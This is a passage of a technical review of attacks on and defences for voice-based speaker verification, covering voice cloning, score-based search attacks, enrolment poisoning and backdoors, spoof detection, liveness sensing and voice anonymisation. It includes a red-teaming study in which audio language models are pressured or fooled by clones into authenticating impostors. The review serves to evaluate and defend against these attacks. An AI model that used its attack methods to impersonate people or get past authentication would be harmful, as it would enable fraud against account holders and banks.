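The evidence for shorter samples is weaker. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio gave an "85 % voice match", but that figure measures resemblance, not how often a verifier accepted the clone. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025) gives some reason to doubt clones made from short samples. It tested whether cloning models could help a verifier judge short recordings by generating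 more speech in the same voice. Lengthening the test recordings this way made little difference, which the paper attributes to the models' difficulty in keeping a speaker's identity consistent from short samples. Clones made from a few seconds of speech probably vary in quality, though this matters less to an attacker who can make many and choose the best.

Good voice clones often pass a strict verifier. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested three cloning systems on a verifier with a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, which is NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000. The clones had an average cosine similarity above 0.55, close to the 0.6–0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of one person. Kamel and colleagues, apparently describing the same study, report that the most successful system, Bert-VITS2, passed 82.7% of the time. A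 very low false acceptance rate for ordinary strangers therefore provides little protection against a clone. However, the researchers fed the audio in digitally, and playing it through a loudspeaker in an echoing room might lower the pass rate.

There is little public evidence on commercial verifiers. The survey reports that Foice, an attack by Jiang and colleagues (2024), often passed the checks of WeChat and Microsoft Azure with a voice generated from a photograph of the target's face, because facial structure and voice are correlated. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that by early 2025 the major providers had restricted or prohibited academic tests of their hosted speaker verification, and that their own request for permission failed. A bank that buys such a service today would have to ask the vendor how often current voice clones pass, or measure it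 itself.

### Perturbing another person's speech

An attacker can also start with a recording x of somebody else and compute a perturbation δ that brings the embedding of x + δ closer to Marta's voiceprint. The perturbation makes many tiny changes to the waveform, each chosen to raise the verifier's score.

How the attacker finds δ depends on what they can see. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which way to nudge each sample value, take a small step and repeat. Kreuk and colleagues (2018) used a one-step version of this calculation to raise a verifier's false positive rate from 4.88% to 94.63%, according to Kamel and colleagues. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the direction by trial and error. FakeBob (2021) passed one older verifier this way in about 90% of attempts, but it needed thousands of queries for each recording.

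An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target model can compute the perturbation on other speaker models and hope that it also works on the target. QFA2SR (2023), an attack of this kind, reached success rates of up to 89.3% on commercial services including Azure, without querying them first. Hwang and colleagues point out that it still needs a recording of the victim.

Perturbations are much less effective when played over the air. TimbreAdv, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), succeeded in 95.1% of digital tests but 50% of tests through a loudspeaker. Some attacks survive playback better, such as PhyTalker (2022), which had a success rate of 85%. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) avoided digital processing by having attackers speak through plastic pipes, whose resonances shifted the voice towards the target's. This worked in 60% of attempts and left no synthetic artefacts for a detector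 to find, but the attacker's natural pitch must already be close to the victim's.

### Searching with the verifier's own scores

Many verifiers return the similarity score along with the decision. An attacker who is refused with a score of 0.45, for example, learns how far off the attempt was as well as that it fell below the threshold τ. Hwang and colleagues show that an attacker who collects enough of these scores doesn't need a recording of the victim.

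Suppose again that embeddings have two entries and that Marta's voiceprint is (0.7, 0.7), which the attacker does not know. Probe recordings with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0.71. These scores are the coordinates of her voiceprint scaled to length 1, so the attacker now knows its direction, which is the only property of the voiceprint that affects cosine similarity.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and the attacker cannot compute them with the target's model. Hwang and colleagues use a speaker model of their own, F, and assume that

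sᵢ ≈ F(vᵢ) · F(e),

where vᵢ is a probe recording, sᵢ the score that the target returns for it, and e the victim's enrolment recording. The approximation is reasonable because models trained for the same task tend to arrange voices in similar ways. Fifty probes give fifty equations, from which the researchers estimate F(e). They then pass the estimate to an "inverse model", a speech synthesiser that they retrained to produce speech with a given embedding, and submit the result.

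A slower, adaptive variant makes small changes to a synthetic voice and follows those that raise the scores. The researchers tested both variants on five open English-language verifiers and two Chinese ones, at the equal-error threshold and at a stricter one that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates.

| Target verifier | Passed after 50 scores, equal-error threshold | Passed after 50 scores, stricter threshold | Average queries for the adaptive attack (equal-error / stricter) |
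|---|---|---|---|
| Redim-S | 91.65% | 59.83% | 200 / 500 |
| Redim-M | 85.47% | 44.33% | 300 / 600 |
| SimAMResNet34 | 76.23% | 34.54% | 400 / 900 |
| SimAMResNet100 | 62.23% | 19.86% | 500 / 1,000 |
| TitaNet-L | 68.46% | 17.03% | 300 / 800 |
| CAM++ (Chinese) | 71.43% | 4.08% | 200 / 1,400 |
| ERes2Net (Chinese) | 87.76% | 16.84% | 200 / 600 |

The adaptive attack eventually succeeded for every target voice in the sample at both thresholds, so a stricter threshold weakens the 50-score attack but only delays the adaptive one. Most of the adaptive attack's speed comes from the inverse model. The same kind of search, run directly on the waveform for the English-language targets, needed an average of 6,300 queries at the equal-error threshold and 13,600 at the stricter one. With YourTTS, an ordinary cloning model, the search succeeded for only 72.6% of targets at the stricter threshold.

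An attacker can obtain scores in several ways. Cloud services return them so that customers can set their own thresholds. An app may show its user only a yes or no while the server's reply contains the score, and the attacker can read that reply. If the check runs on a device the attacker has, they can read the score from its memory.

The experiment didn't include a commercial verifier or a check for a live speaker. The researchers expect the attack to work on commercial systems because those use similar networks, which is plausible but untested. Desensitising Marta's stored recordings wouldn't help against the attack, which doesn't use them.

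### Corrupting enrolment or training

An attacker with access to enrolment can change the voiceprint instead of imitating Marta's voice. If the attacker adds recordings of their own voice to Marta's, the averaging step moves v towards the attacker's embedding. Suppose the two voices have embeddings at right angles, so the attacker would normally score 0. If half the enrolment phrases are the attacker's, the voiceprint points midway between the two embeddings and each person scores 0.71, enough to pass a threshold of 0.60. If one phrase in three is the attacker's, the attacker scores 0.45 and fails. Marta still passes in both cases, so she might notice nothing.

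In 2023, the developers of Guardian, a defence against such poisoning, demonstrated a two-stage version of the attack. They gave 10% of the training data the wrong speaker's label, then mixed the attacker's samples into the victim's enrolment so that they made up half of it. According to Kamel and colleagues, up to 90% of attempts succeeded while the verifier's overall accuracy stayed high.

The survey objects that few attackers can reach the training pipeline, and that the experiment used ten enrolment samples, whereas real systems use one to three. The first objection is strong. The second is less clear-cut, because fewer samples give an attacker fewer chances to insert a false one, but one false sample out of two makes up half the voiceprint.

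Published defences look for accounts or samples whose voices do not belong together. Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) combined a neural network with a method that classifies each sample by the known samples most similar to it, and tested the combination with 5% of the training data poisoned. It detected poisoning more accurately than Guardian on datasets including VoxCeleb. Kamel and colleagues rank the two defences but give no detection rate for either, so an operator cannot use their comparison to estimate how many poisoned accounts would go undetected.

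An attacker can also corrupt a verifier with a backdoor, by poisoning its training data so that it accepts anyone who supplies a hidden trigger. Ultrasonic triggers worked in 95–100% of attempts with less than 5% of the data poisoned, but they fail if the system discards high frequencies before analysis. Backdoors are mainly a risk for manufacturers who train on recordings from third parties or the open web. The more practical weakness in Marta's home is that the Echo enrolled a stranger who asked "who am I?", which an attacker can exploit without machine learning.

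### Impersonation aimed at audio language models

When an audio language model verifies the speaker, an attacker can try to persuade it as well as imitate the voice. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 400 authentication samples in three classes. In 100 "identity verification bypass" samples, a synthetic speaker uses urgency or distress and gives an incomplete authorisation phrase. Another 100, called "hybrid spoofing", combine similar persuasion with background sounds such as footsteps. The remaining 200 test voice cloning. They pair 100 genuine wake-word recordings, each about two seconds long, with clones made by the synthesiser F5-TTS, and use each pair under two different instructions. The model heard the genuine recording as enrolment and the clone as the authentication attempt.

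The table covers a selection of the models and shows the percentage of attacks each one refused. The "assistant" instruction is to wake only for the model's user. The "door" instruction tells the model that it is in charge of a top-secret laboratory and that either kind of error would be catastrophic.

| Model | Bypass | Hybrid | Clone, assistant | Clone, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 98 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
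| GPT-4o mini Audio | 100 | 100 | 92 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 97 | 1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 93 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen2-Audio (open) | 42 | 71 | 85 | 100 |
| OpenS2S (open) | 97 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| Step-Audio2 (open) | 37 | 15 | 9 | 93 |

Closed models refused about 97% of the first two classes on average, and open models about 55%. On clones, closed models refused 44.9% and open models 45.0%. Refusing the first two classes seems to depend more on the words than on the voice, since a model can refuse an incomplete passphrase without knowing who spoke it. The closed models' text-based counterparts refused 91–100% of the text versions of the bypass samples.

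The refusal rates for cloned voices don't alone show how well a model tells a clone from the real speaker, because the test doesn't count genuine users turned away. A model that refused everybody would score 100%. OpenS2S went from 0 to 100% on the same recordings when only the instruction changed, which looks more like a switch from always accepting to always refusing than a better ability to tell voices apart. Li and colleagues recommend strict instructions as a simple defence, but the evidence for this is incomplete without a matching count of refusals for the real Marta. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current assistants.

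### Frauds that deceived people

The largest recent case involved a cloned voice but, as far as the reports show, no voiceprint system. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reports that fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private bank. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. The authorities recovered roughly €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing. Both banks declined to comment.

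A year earlier, callers had used a fake voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy business owners for money to free journalists supposedly held in the Middle East. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reported that the oil businessman Massimo Moratti paid about €1 million, so here too the voice deceived a person. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reported that investigators found nearly that sum in a Dutch account and blocked it.

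Kamel and colleagues list three older cases in which criminals took €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019, about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, and $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024, after an employee joined a video call with several fake executives. They take these cases as proof that weaknesses in voice authentication already enable large-scale fraud, but their survey mentions no voiceprint check in any of them. The cases do show that criminals can obtain convincing clones and that people act on them. How often criminals use such clones against automated checks remains unclear.

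### Hidden scores, limited attempts, random phrases and a second factor

Hiding the scores is the direct defence against the attacks described by Hwang and colleagues. If the service returns only "accepted" or "refused", the attacker loses the equations used in the 50-score attack and the gradual feedback used in the adaptive one. The attacker can still search, but much more slowly. An earlier attack called Occam, which uses only the decisions, needs at least 10,000 queries and a recording of the victim. The operator has to remove the score from the server's reply as well as from the screen. Hiding scores does not stop replays, clones or perturbations computed on other models, since none of these needs a score.

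Limits on attempts also work best against search. NIST's rule of switching a biometric off after 50 failures would end the adaptive attack long before its average of several hundred queries. It would also stop the 50-score attack, which needs a 51st attempt to submit the forged speech. NIST allows 100 failures for systems with attack detection, which would be enough to complete the 50-score attack. If a successful login resets the count, an attacker could also avoid the limit by spreading the probes between Marta's own logins.

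Voice clones need far fewer tries. A clone that passes 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵).

Prompting for random phrases defeats a recording made in advance, provided that the system checks the words as well as the voice and chooses from too many words for an attacker to splice the phrase together from old recordings. It is weak against synthesis, because a cloning model can generate any sentence the attacker types. A short time limit makes typing harder but hardly affects live voice conversion, where the attacker repeats the phrase aloud. Random phrases also don't stop an attacker who has corrupted the enrolment, since that attacker can answer in their own voice.

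A second factor that does not depend on the voice can stop all of these attacks. If Marta's phone displays "200 euros to Ana" and requires her passcode, an attacker who has only her voice cannot make the payment, however good the clone. Someone who has also stolen the phone and knows the passcode would still succeed, as would a caller who persuades Marta to approve the payment.

Fideuram's chairman was in that last position. He gave the instruction in his own name, so a stronger identity check would have confirmed that the right person was asking for the transfers. Calling the chief executive back on a number the bank already held would have been more likely to expose the fraud.

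## Detecting replayed and machine-made speech

A speaker verifier often accepts a good clone of a user's voice, so an assistant also needs a spoofing countermeasure, or detector for short. The detector scores how likely each recording is to be live human speech, and the assistant compares that score with a threshold separate from the verifier's.

### Traces of a machine in the sound

Speech synthesisers and voice converters leave faint irregularities in the signal, often as localised disturbances at high frequencies, according to Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*. A replay contains the real user's own speech, so a detector has to rely on how the loudspeaker changes the sound and on the echo of a second room. Developers train a neural network to detect these traces from labelled examples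 of genuine and fake speech, rather than writing rules for them.

Most strong detectors now start with a self-supervised speech encoder, a large network that learns to represent speech in detail by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. Each layer of the encoder turns every short slice of sound into a vector. A much smaller network, trained on the genuine and fake examples, computes the score from those vectors.

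Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues used W2V-BERT 2.0, an encoder with 24 layers and about 600 million parameters, trained on 4.5 million hours of speech. They left the encoder unchanged and trained about 7 million further parameters, some of which form vectors that steer it at every layer. One set of vectors steers it towards recognising the speaker and another towards detecting fakes. The speaker branch drew mainly on layers 17 to 21, while the detection branch drew on layers 19 to 21 and on layers 2 and 3, where fine acoustic detail is still present. One encoder can therefore serve both checks, provided that each check has its own vectors and its own mix of layers.

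### Three kinds of trial and one cost

Researchers test the combined system with three kinds of trial. In a target trial, the enrolled person speaks live. In an impostor trial, also called a "non-target" trial, someone else speaks live in their own voice. In a spoof trial, the system receives replayed or machine-made speech. The system should accept only target trials.

A single equal error rate is a poor summary of such a test. If researchers pool impostors and spoofs, the result depends on how many of each the test happens to contain. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a cost instead, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function. It needs one score per trial, however the system produced it. At a threshold τ,

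a-DCF(τ) = C_miss · π_tar · P_miss(τ) + C_fa,non · π_non · P_fa,non(τ) + C_fa,spf · π_spf · P_fa,spf(τ).

P_miss is the share of target trials that the system rejects, and P_fa,non and P_fa,spf are the shares of impostor and spoof trials that it accepts. Each π is the share of attempts that the operator assumes will be of that kind, and each C is the penalty for the corresponding mistake. The a-DCF is the average penalty per attempt.

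ASVspoof 5, the main public test of spoofing detection, assumes that 94.05% of attempts are genuine, 0.95% come from impostors and 5% are spoofs. It sets the cost of a false acceptance at ten times that of a false refusal. After scaling, the measure becomes

a-DCF = 1.58 · P_miss + 0.16 · P_fa,non + 0.84 · P_fa,spf.

A perfect system scores 0, and one that accepts everybody scores 1. These weights are a convention. A bank might lose far more from one fraudulent transfer than from ten refusals, so it should put its own costs into the formula.

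Published results usually give the *minimum* a-DCF, which is the value at the threshold that works best once the correct answers are known. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand and will usually do somewhat worse.

### Checking in sequence

The simplest design runs the two checks one after the other and accepts a request only if both accept it. If a verifier passes 80% of clones, a detector misses 10% of them, and their errors are independent, 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% of clones get through. However, the combined system rejects Marta more often than either check would alone. If the verifier wrongly rejects her 3% of the time and the detector 5%, together they reject her about 7.9% of the time (1 − 0.97 × 0.95).

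The detector is well worth having when judged on the ASVspoof 5 scale. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 0.1% of live strangers. Without the detector, its a-DCF would be about 0.72, nearly all of it from accepted clones. With the detector, the a-DCF would fall to about 0.19, almost two-thirds of it from refusing Marta. The 8% would still be just over the 7% limit that NIST sets for attacks on the biometrics it does allow.

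Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A noisy kitchen could make both checks refuse Marta at once, so the two sets of refusals would overlap and the combined rate would be closer to 5%. For clones, the overlap probably helps the attacker, since a synthesiser that reproduces her voice more faithfully may also leave fewer traces. However, dependence alone could raise the 8% to at most 10%, because the detector catches the other 90% regardless of the verifier's result. The 10% miss rate is a bigger concern because it comes from tests on familiar attacks. If the detector missed half the clones from a new synthesiser, 40% of them would pass both checks.

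An older measure, the tandem detection cost function, assumes that the two checks err independently within each kind of trial. Shim and colleagues point out that the a-DCF avoids this assumption because it counts the system's final decisions.

### Fusing the scores

Making yes-or-no decisions in sequence discards information, because narrowly passing both checks counts the same as passing both confidently. Fusion combines the two scores, then applies one threshold to the result.

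Averaging the scores is a common method, but a high speaker score can then outweigh strong evidence of a fake. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, use a rule derived from decision theory:

s = −log[(1 − ρ) · e^(−ℓ₁) + ρ · e^(−ℓ₂)].

Both ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are log-likelihood ratios. The first compares how probable the recording is if Marta spoke it live with how probable it is if a live stranger did. The second replaces the live stranger with a spoof. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects the proportion of unwanted attempts that are spoofs.

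In this example, ρ = 0.5 and the threshold is 0. A convincing clone might have ℓ₁ = 5, because it sounds like Marta, and ℓ₂ = −3, because the detector found traces of synthesis. The average is 1, so averaging would accept the clone. The formula gives about −2.3, so the system rejects it. If Marta herself scores 5 and 3, the formula gives 3.6 and she passes. The lower value dominates the result, as it should in a security check. On ASVspoof 5, non-linear fusion of this kind consistently beat linear fusion, and the best version reached a minimum a-DCF of 0.196.

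Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues multiply two numbers, the detector's estimated probability that the speech is genuine and the cosine similarity after it passes through a squashing function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They describe the product as high only when both checks accept. But the formula is much better at rejecting fakes than strangers. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so σ returns only values from 0.27 to 0.73. Marta, with a similarity of 0.7, gets 0.67, and a stranger with 0.1 still gets 0.53. If the detector then gave Marta's speech a 78% probability of being genuine and the stranger's 100%, the stranger would have the higher product.

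### Training one model for both jobs

Developers can also train the two parts together, so that each adjusts to the other's mistakes. *ELEAT-SAGA* (Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) multiplies the speaker embedding by the detector's score inside the network, so the embedding of a suspected fake shrinks towards zero before it reaches the final layers.

When a single model both verifies speakers and detects spoofs, it is usually harder to find out why it refused someone. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that has three outputs: target, impostor and spoof. An operator can see whether the model took a speaker for a stranger or a machine, and can change the assumed frequency of spoofs without retraining. Accuracy varied greatly between datasets. The minimum a-DCF (lower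 is better) was about 0.13 on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech and fakes, but 0.60 on ASVspoof 5, slightly worse than two existing models of the same general type.

Audio language models can also perform the combined task after training. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on sorting ASVspoof 5 pairs into the three kinds of trial. Without extra training, Qwen-Audio classified 28% of pairs correctly and SALMONN 44%. Fine-tuning raised both to about 85%.

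Adding a training signal that rewarded telling speakers apart cut SALMONN's accuracy at spotting fakes from 96% to 21%, and the researchers had to add a second signal to restore it. The final version had a better a-DCF than three conventional systems the researchers built for comparison (0.19 against 0.31 to 0.41), but a worse equal error rate (22% against 13–14%). The researchers tested on a sample of 20,000 pairs. Teaching the model to explain its decisions didn't improve its overall accuracy.

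### ASVspoof 5

Earlier editions of the ASVspoof contest used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which uses audiobook recordings by almost 2,000 people, each with their own microphone and room. The evaluation set for detectors contains 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings.

The organisers had volunteers build the attacks in stages. One group made synthetic speech, which the organisers used to train stand-in verifiers and detectors. A second group cloned voices, tested the clones on these stand-ins and tuned its cloning systems to fool both. The evaluation set contains 16 attacks absent from the training data. Six are speech synthesisers and three are voice converters. For the other seven, the organisers passed fakes through adversarial filters, which apply computed changes to the sound. The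 Malafide filter targets the detector, and the Malacopula filter targets the verifier.

The organisers also ran genuine and fake recordings through codecs, which compress sound for calls and storage. These included MP3, telephone codecs such as AMR, and Encodec, which uses a neural network. Compression can erase the traces of synthesis and can leave its own traces on genuine speech. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) describes a detector that was nearly perfect on every attack in ASVspoof 5, but whose errors came from compressed recordings of real people.

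A speaker verifier does poorly on this test by itself. The organisers' verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN, had an equal error rate of 5% against live strangers, but its minimum a-DCF was 0.69 once spoofs were included. Adding AASIST, a spoof detector that had done well in earlier contests, lowered this only to 0.68. The best score was 0.28 among teams restricted to the contest's training data, and 0.076 among teams allowed to use outside data and pre-trained encoders. All the top entries combined separate speaker and spoof scores.

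The contest also exposed a problem with thresholds. Among detectors tested alone and allowed to use outside data, the winner had an equal error rate of 2.59%, yet it accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above that threshold. Rescaling the scores can correct this, but the operator needs suitable recordings to do it. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a later evaluation also titled *ASVspoof 5*, conclude from 53 teams' entries that performance still falls under adversarial attacks and neural compression.

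### Results on unfamiliar attacks

A newer contest, WildSpoof, uses speech recorded outside the studio. Some teams build speech synthesisers and others build systems to resist spoofing (Wu, Jung and colleagues, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*, 2025). *SpoofCeleb* (2024) supplies the training data. It covers 1,251 speakers and 23 synthesis systems, and both the synthesisers and the detectors were trained on everyday recordings.

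Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026) entered a fused system with a jointly trained back end, described in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM Tasks*. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026) entered a detector followed by three averaged verifiers, described in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*. The table shows their results alongside those of the unified encoder.

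| System | Test | Minimum a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| Unified encoder (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues) | SpoofCeleb, after training on SpoofCeleb | 0.038 |
| Unified encoder (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues) | ASVspoof 5, after training on ASVspoof 5 | 0.092 |
| Fused entry (Kurnaz and colleagues, 2026) | WildSpoof progress set | 0.0515 |
| Fused entry (Kurnaz and colleagues, 2026) | WildSpoof final set | 0.2163 |
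| Sequential entry (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues) | SpoofCeleb | 0.0375 |
| Sequential entry (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues) | ASVspoof 5 | about 0.40 |

The two contest entries did well on data like their training data, but their weighted error scores were about four and eleven times as high on other data. The sequential entry's score rose from 0.0375 to 0.40. Even if accepted spoofs accounted for the whole score, the entry accepted at most 4.5% of spoofs at the lower score and 48% at the higher one. Kurnaz and colleagues suspect that the final set contained harder or unseen conditions, but they could not check because the organisers had not yet released the answers.

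The unified encoder's result of 0.092 would have come second among the ASVspoof 5 entries that used outside data or encoders. It is a fair test of performance on unfamiliar attacks, because none of the 16 attacks in the evaluation set appear in the training set. It is a weaker test of performance on unfamiliar phone lines, because the researchers trained the system on speech processed with the same seven codecs that the test uses.

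In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) try to prepare for unknown conditions by combining encoders trained on speech with encoders trained on general audio. They also randomly shift the features during training to imitate new synthesisers and recording conditions.

Neural codecs make generalisation harder still, because some speech generators use them. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), two detectors with error rates of 8–9% on ASVspoof 5 had rates of 31–45% on fakes made with neural codecs. Retraining them on codec-made fakes alone reduced those rates to 10–22%, but they then did worse than guessing on ASVspoof 5. If a phone service carries calls with a neural codec, a detector that has learned to treat the codec's traces as signs of a fake may reject Marta's real voice.

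The best detectors now perform much better than those in the 2024 contest. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company report from November, gives an equal error rate of 0.14% on the full ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, less than an eighteenth of the contest's lowest. The company used different training data from the contestants, so some of the gain may come from the data. Since the detector does not check who is speaking, its result cannot be compared with the a-DCF figures. The result shows that the 2024 attacks are no longer very hard for the best detectors to catch, so results on newer or unfamiliar fakes are a better guide to today's risk.

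### The hardest attacks

Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues list their detector's equal error rate for each ASVspoof 5 attack. The rate was highest, at 7.74%, for a ready-made version of the voice-cloning model YourTTS and lowest, at 0.48%, for XTTS, another ready-made model that imitates a voice from a short sample. The general type of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to detect.

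Adversarial filters are a more consistent problem. Each row of this table compares an attack with a filtered version of the same attack.

| Attack | Error without filter | Filter added | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS (synthesis) | 0.76% | Malafide | 3.48% |
| ToucanTTS variant (synthesis) | 1.49% | Malacopula | 4.97% |
| DiffVC (conversion) | 1.61% | Malacopula | 4.16% |
| In-house conversion with real background noise | 0.88% | Malacopula | 4.16% |

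Malacopula was designed to attack the verifier, but in these results it also multiplied the detector's error by between 2.5 and 5. This is direct evidence that the verifier and detector do not fail independently, since one change to the sound can make a fake both more like Marta and harder to detect. Compression had less effect. The detector's error stayed between 2.9% and 3.5% in six of the seven codec conditions and rose to 4.5% in a mixed telephone condition.

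Attackers can also use adversarial perturbations to make the detector accept a fake as genuine. ARCAS 290M detected at least 99.9% of fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including both adversarial filters. However, those filters were finalised before the company built its detector, and a new filter tuned against ARCAS 290M would be a harder test. Ultrasonic commands and perturbations aimed at the language model need other defences.

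### Replay and physical liveness checks

ASVspoof 5 assumes that the attacker feeds audio straight into a telephone connection, and it contains no speech replayed through a loudspeaker. Even an excellent score on it gives little assurance that a system would stop a thief who stands in Marta's kitchen and plays a recording of her voice. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) tested replay separately, with simulated rooms and equipment, and *The Vietnamese Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification Challenge 2025* (Phuong, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) included replay among its spoofs.

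A physical liveness check looks for evidence that a body produced the sound. An early example is VAuth, which Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017) describe in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*. The user wears an accelerometer, a motion sensor, in glasses, an earbud or a necklace, and it records the skin vibrations caused by speaking. After the wake word, software compares this signal with the sound from the assistant's microphone, segment by segment, and passes on only the parts that match. This blocks a loudspeaker across the room, even if it reproduces the user's voice perfectly, because it doesn't produce matching vibrations in the sensor.

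The researchers tested VAuth with 18 people, who each spoke 30 commands. It matched more than 97% of genuine commands, with false positives below 0.1%. It also worked in five languages and while the wearer was jogging. It added a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and the battery lasted a week. Very loud sound might shake the sensor directly, and the researchers included this attack in their threat model.

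VAuth needs no voiceprint. It shows that the sensor's wearer spoke the command, and Feng and colleagues assume the wearer is the owner. A thief who wears Marta's glasses can therefore give commands in any voice. A lost sensor is easier to replace than a stolen voice, because Marta can unpair it and pair a new one. VAuth also checks the whole command, which fixes the weakness of the home devices that checked only the wake word.

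Later approaches try to avoid the need for a wearable. A phone held close to the mouth can pick up the burst of breath that accompanies sounds such as "p", though this check is of little use from across a room. A smart speaker with several microphones can compare how the sound reaches each of them. VAuth's method suits a user who already wears earbuds with a suitable sensor, but a visitor without one would have no sensor signal to match against the spoken command.

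## Removing identity from the speech signal

Voice anonymisation is meant to let software or an analyst work with what Marta said without getting a usable sample of her voice. It doesn't check the words for malicious commands, so any in the original recording remain in the anonymised version.

Most anonymisation software follows one of two designs. Voice conversion replaces the speaker's voice but reuses much of the original sound, while a cascade transcribes the speech and synthesises new speech from the text.

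### Converting the voice

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical voice-conversion system, B1, in their report on the third VoicePrivacy Challenge, a contest for anonymisation systems. B1 first extracts three things from the recording: content features, which are vectors representing the sounds of the words; the pitch curve; and a speaker embedding. It compares the embedding with those of a pool of other people, finds the 200 least similar, picks 100 of these at random and averages them. A synthesiser then combines the averaged embedding with the original content features and pitch. The result should sound like somebody who doesn't exist, known as a pseudo-speaker. B1 makes a new random selection for each recording, so two of Marta's commands come out in different voices.

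Speech doesn't separate cleanly into these parts, so the content features and pitch that B1 passes on still carry traces of the speaker. Later systems reduce this leak with vector quantisation, which replaces each content vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. This tends to remove small differences between speakers, but it can also remove differences between words.

Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Features*, varied the length of the list. With 65,536 entries, a speech recogniser got 2.6% of the words wrong, and with 2,048 shorter entries it got 11.4% wrong. The coarser rounding hardly improved privacy. When they also trained the network to remove whatever a classifier could use to recognise the speaker, the word error rate rose above 60% in every configuration. Their better system sounded robotic, with an estimated quality of 1.6 out of 5, but this would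 matter little to an assistant that only needs the words. The low word error rate may overstate the system's accuracy, because they trained it with the same type of speech encoder that the test's recogniser uses.

### Transcribing the words and speaking them again

In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, an optional filter removes names and numbers, and a synthesiser reads the remaining text in another voice. Only text passes between the stages, so the speaker's pitch, rhythm and accent are lost unless the designer deliberately carries them over. The filter is included because the words can still identify the speaker, for example if they contain a home address.

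A cascade normally waits for a finished recording. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026) describes one that works during a live conversation. It recognises speech in blocks of 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, looks for personal information in each block and starts speaking the result. The median delay at the start of an utterance was 717 milliseconds, of which the recogniser accounted for 669. However, the output lasted about a third longer than the input, so if someone talked for 30 seconds without a pause, the synthetic voice would finish about 10 seconds after them.

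Making the system fast also reduced accuracy. The recogniser used in the evaluation got 11.4% of words wrong on the system's output, compared with 1.8% on the original speech. The filter for personal details was less reliable still. On a collection of dialogue transcripts, one of the better detectors exactly identified only 59% of the personal details. On spoken commands, the detectors' scores, which account for both missed and false detections, fell from 83–88% with perfect transcripts to 48–55% with the streaming recogniser's transcripts. Any name the filter misses is still sent, spoken in the new voice. The filter also cannot be applied to the copy used to carry out Marta's transfer, because the bank needs Ana's name to send her the money.

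### Changing the sound before the microphone

Software anonymises speech only after a microphone has recorded it, which is too late if an attacker controls the device. A lecturer using a hall's microphone cannot check whether an attacker does. *Before the Mic* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents EchoMask, a 3D-printed attachment that distorts the sound before it reaches the microphone. It needs no power or software and adds negligible delay.

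EchoMask contains small cavities that resonate at around 500 hertz and disturb the band from about 300 to 700 hertz. The lowest resonance of the vocal tract falls around this range and depends strongly on the speaker's anatomy. Higher frequencies and context carry much of the information needed to recognise words. Three resonators face in different directions, so the disturbance persists when the speaker turns their head. A sliding block inside shifts the resonance as the speaker moves, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn the pattern of disturbance and subtract it.

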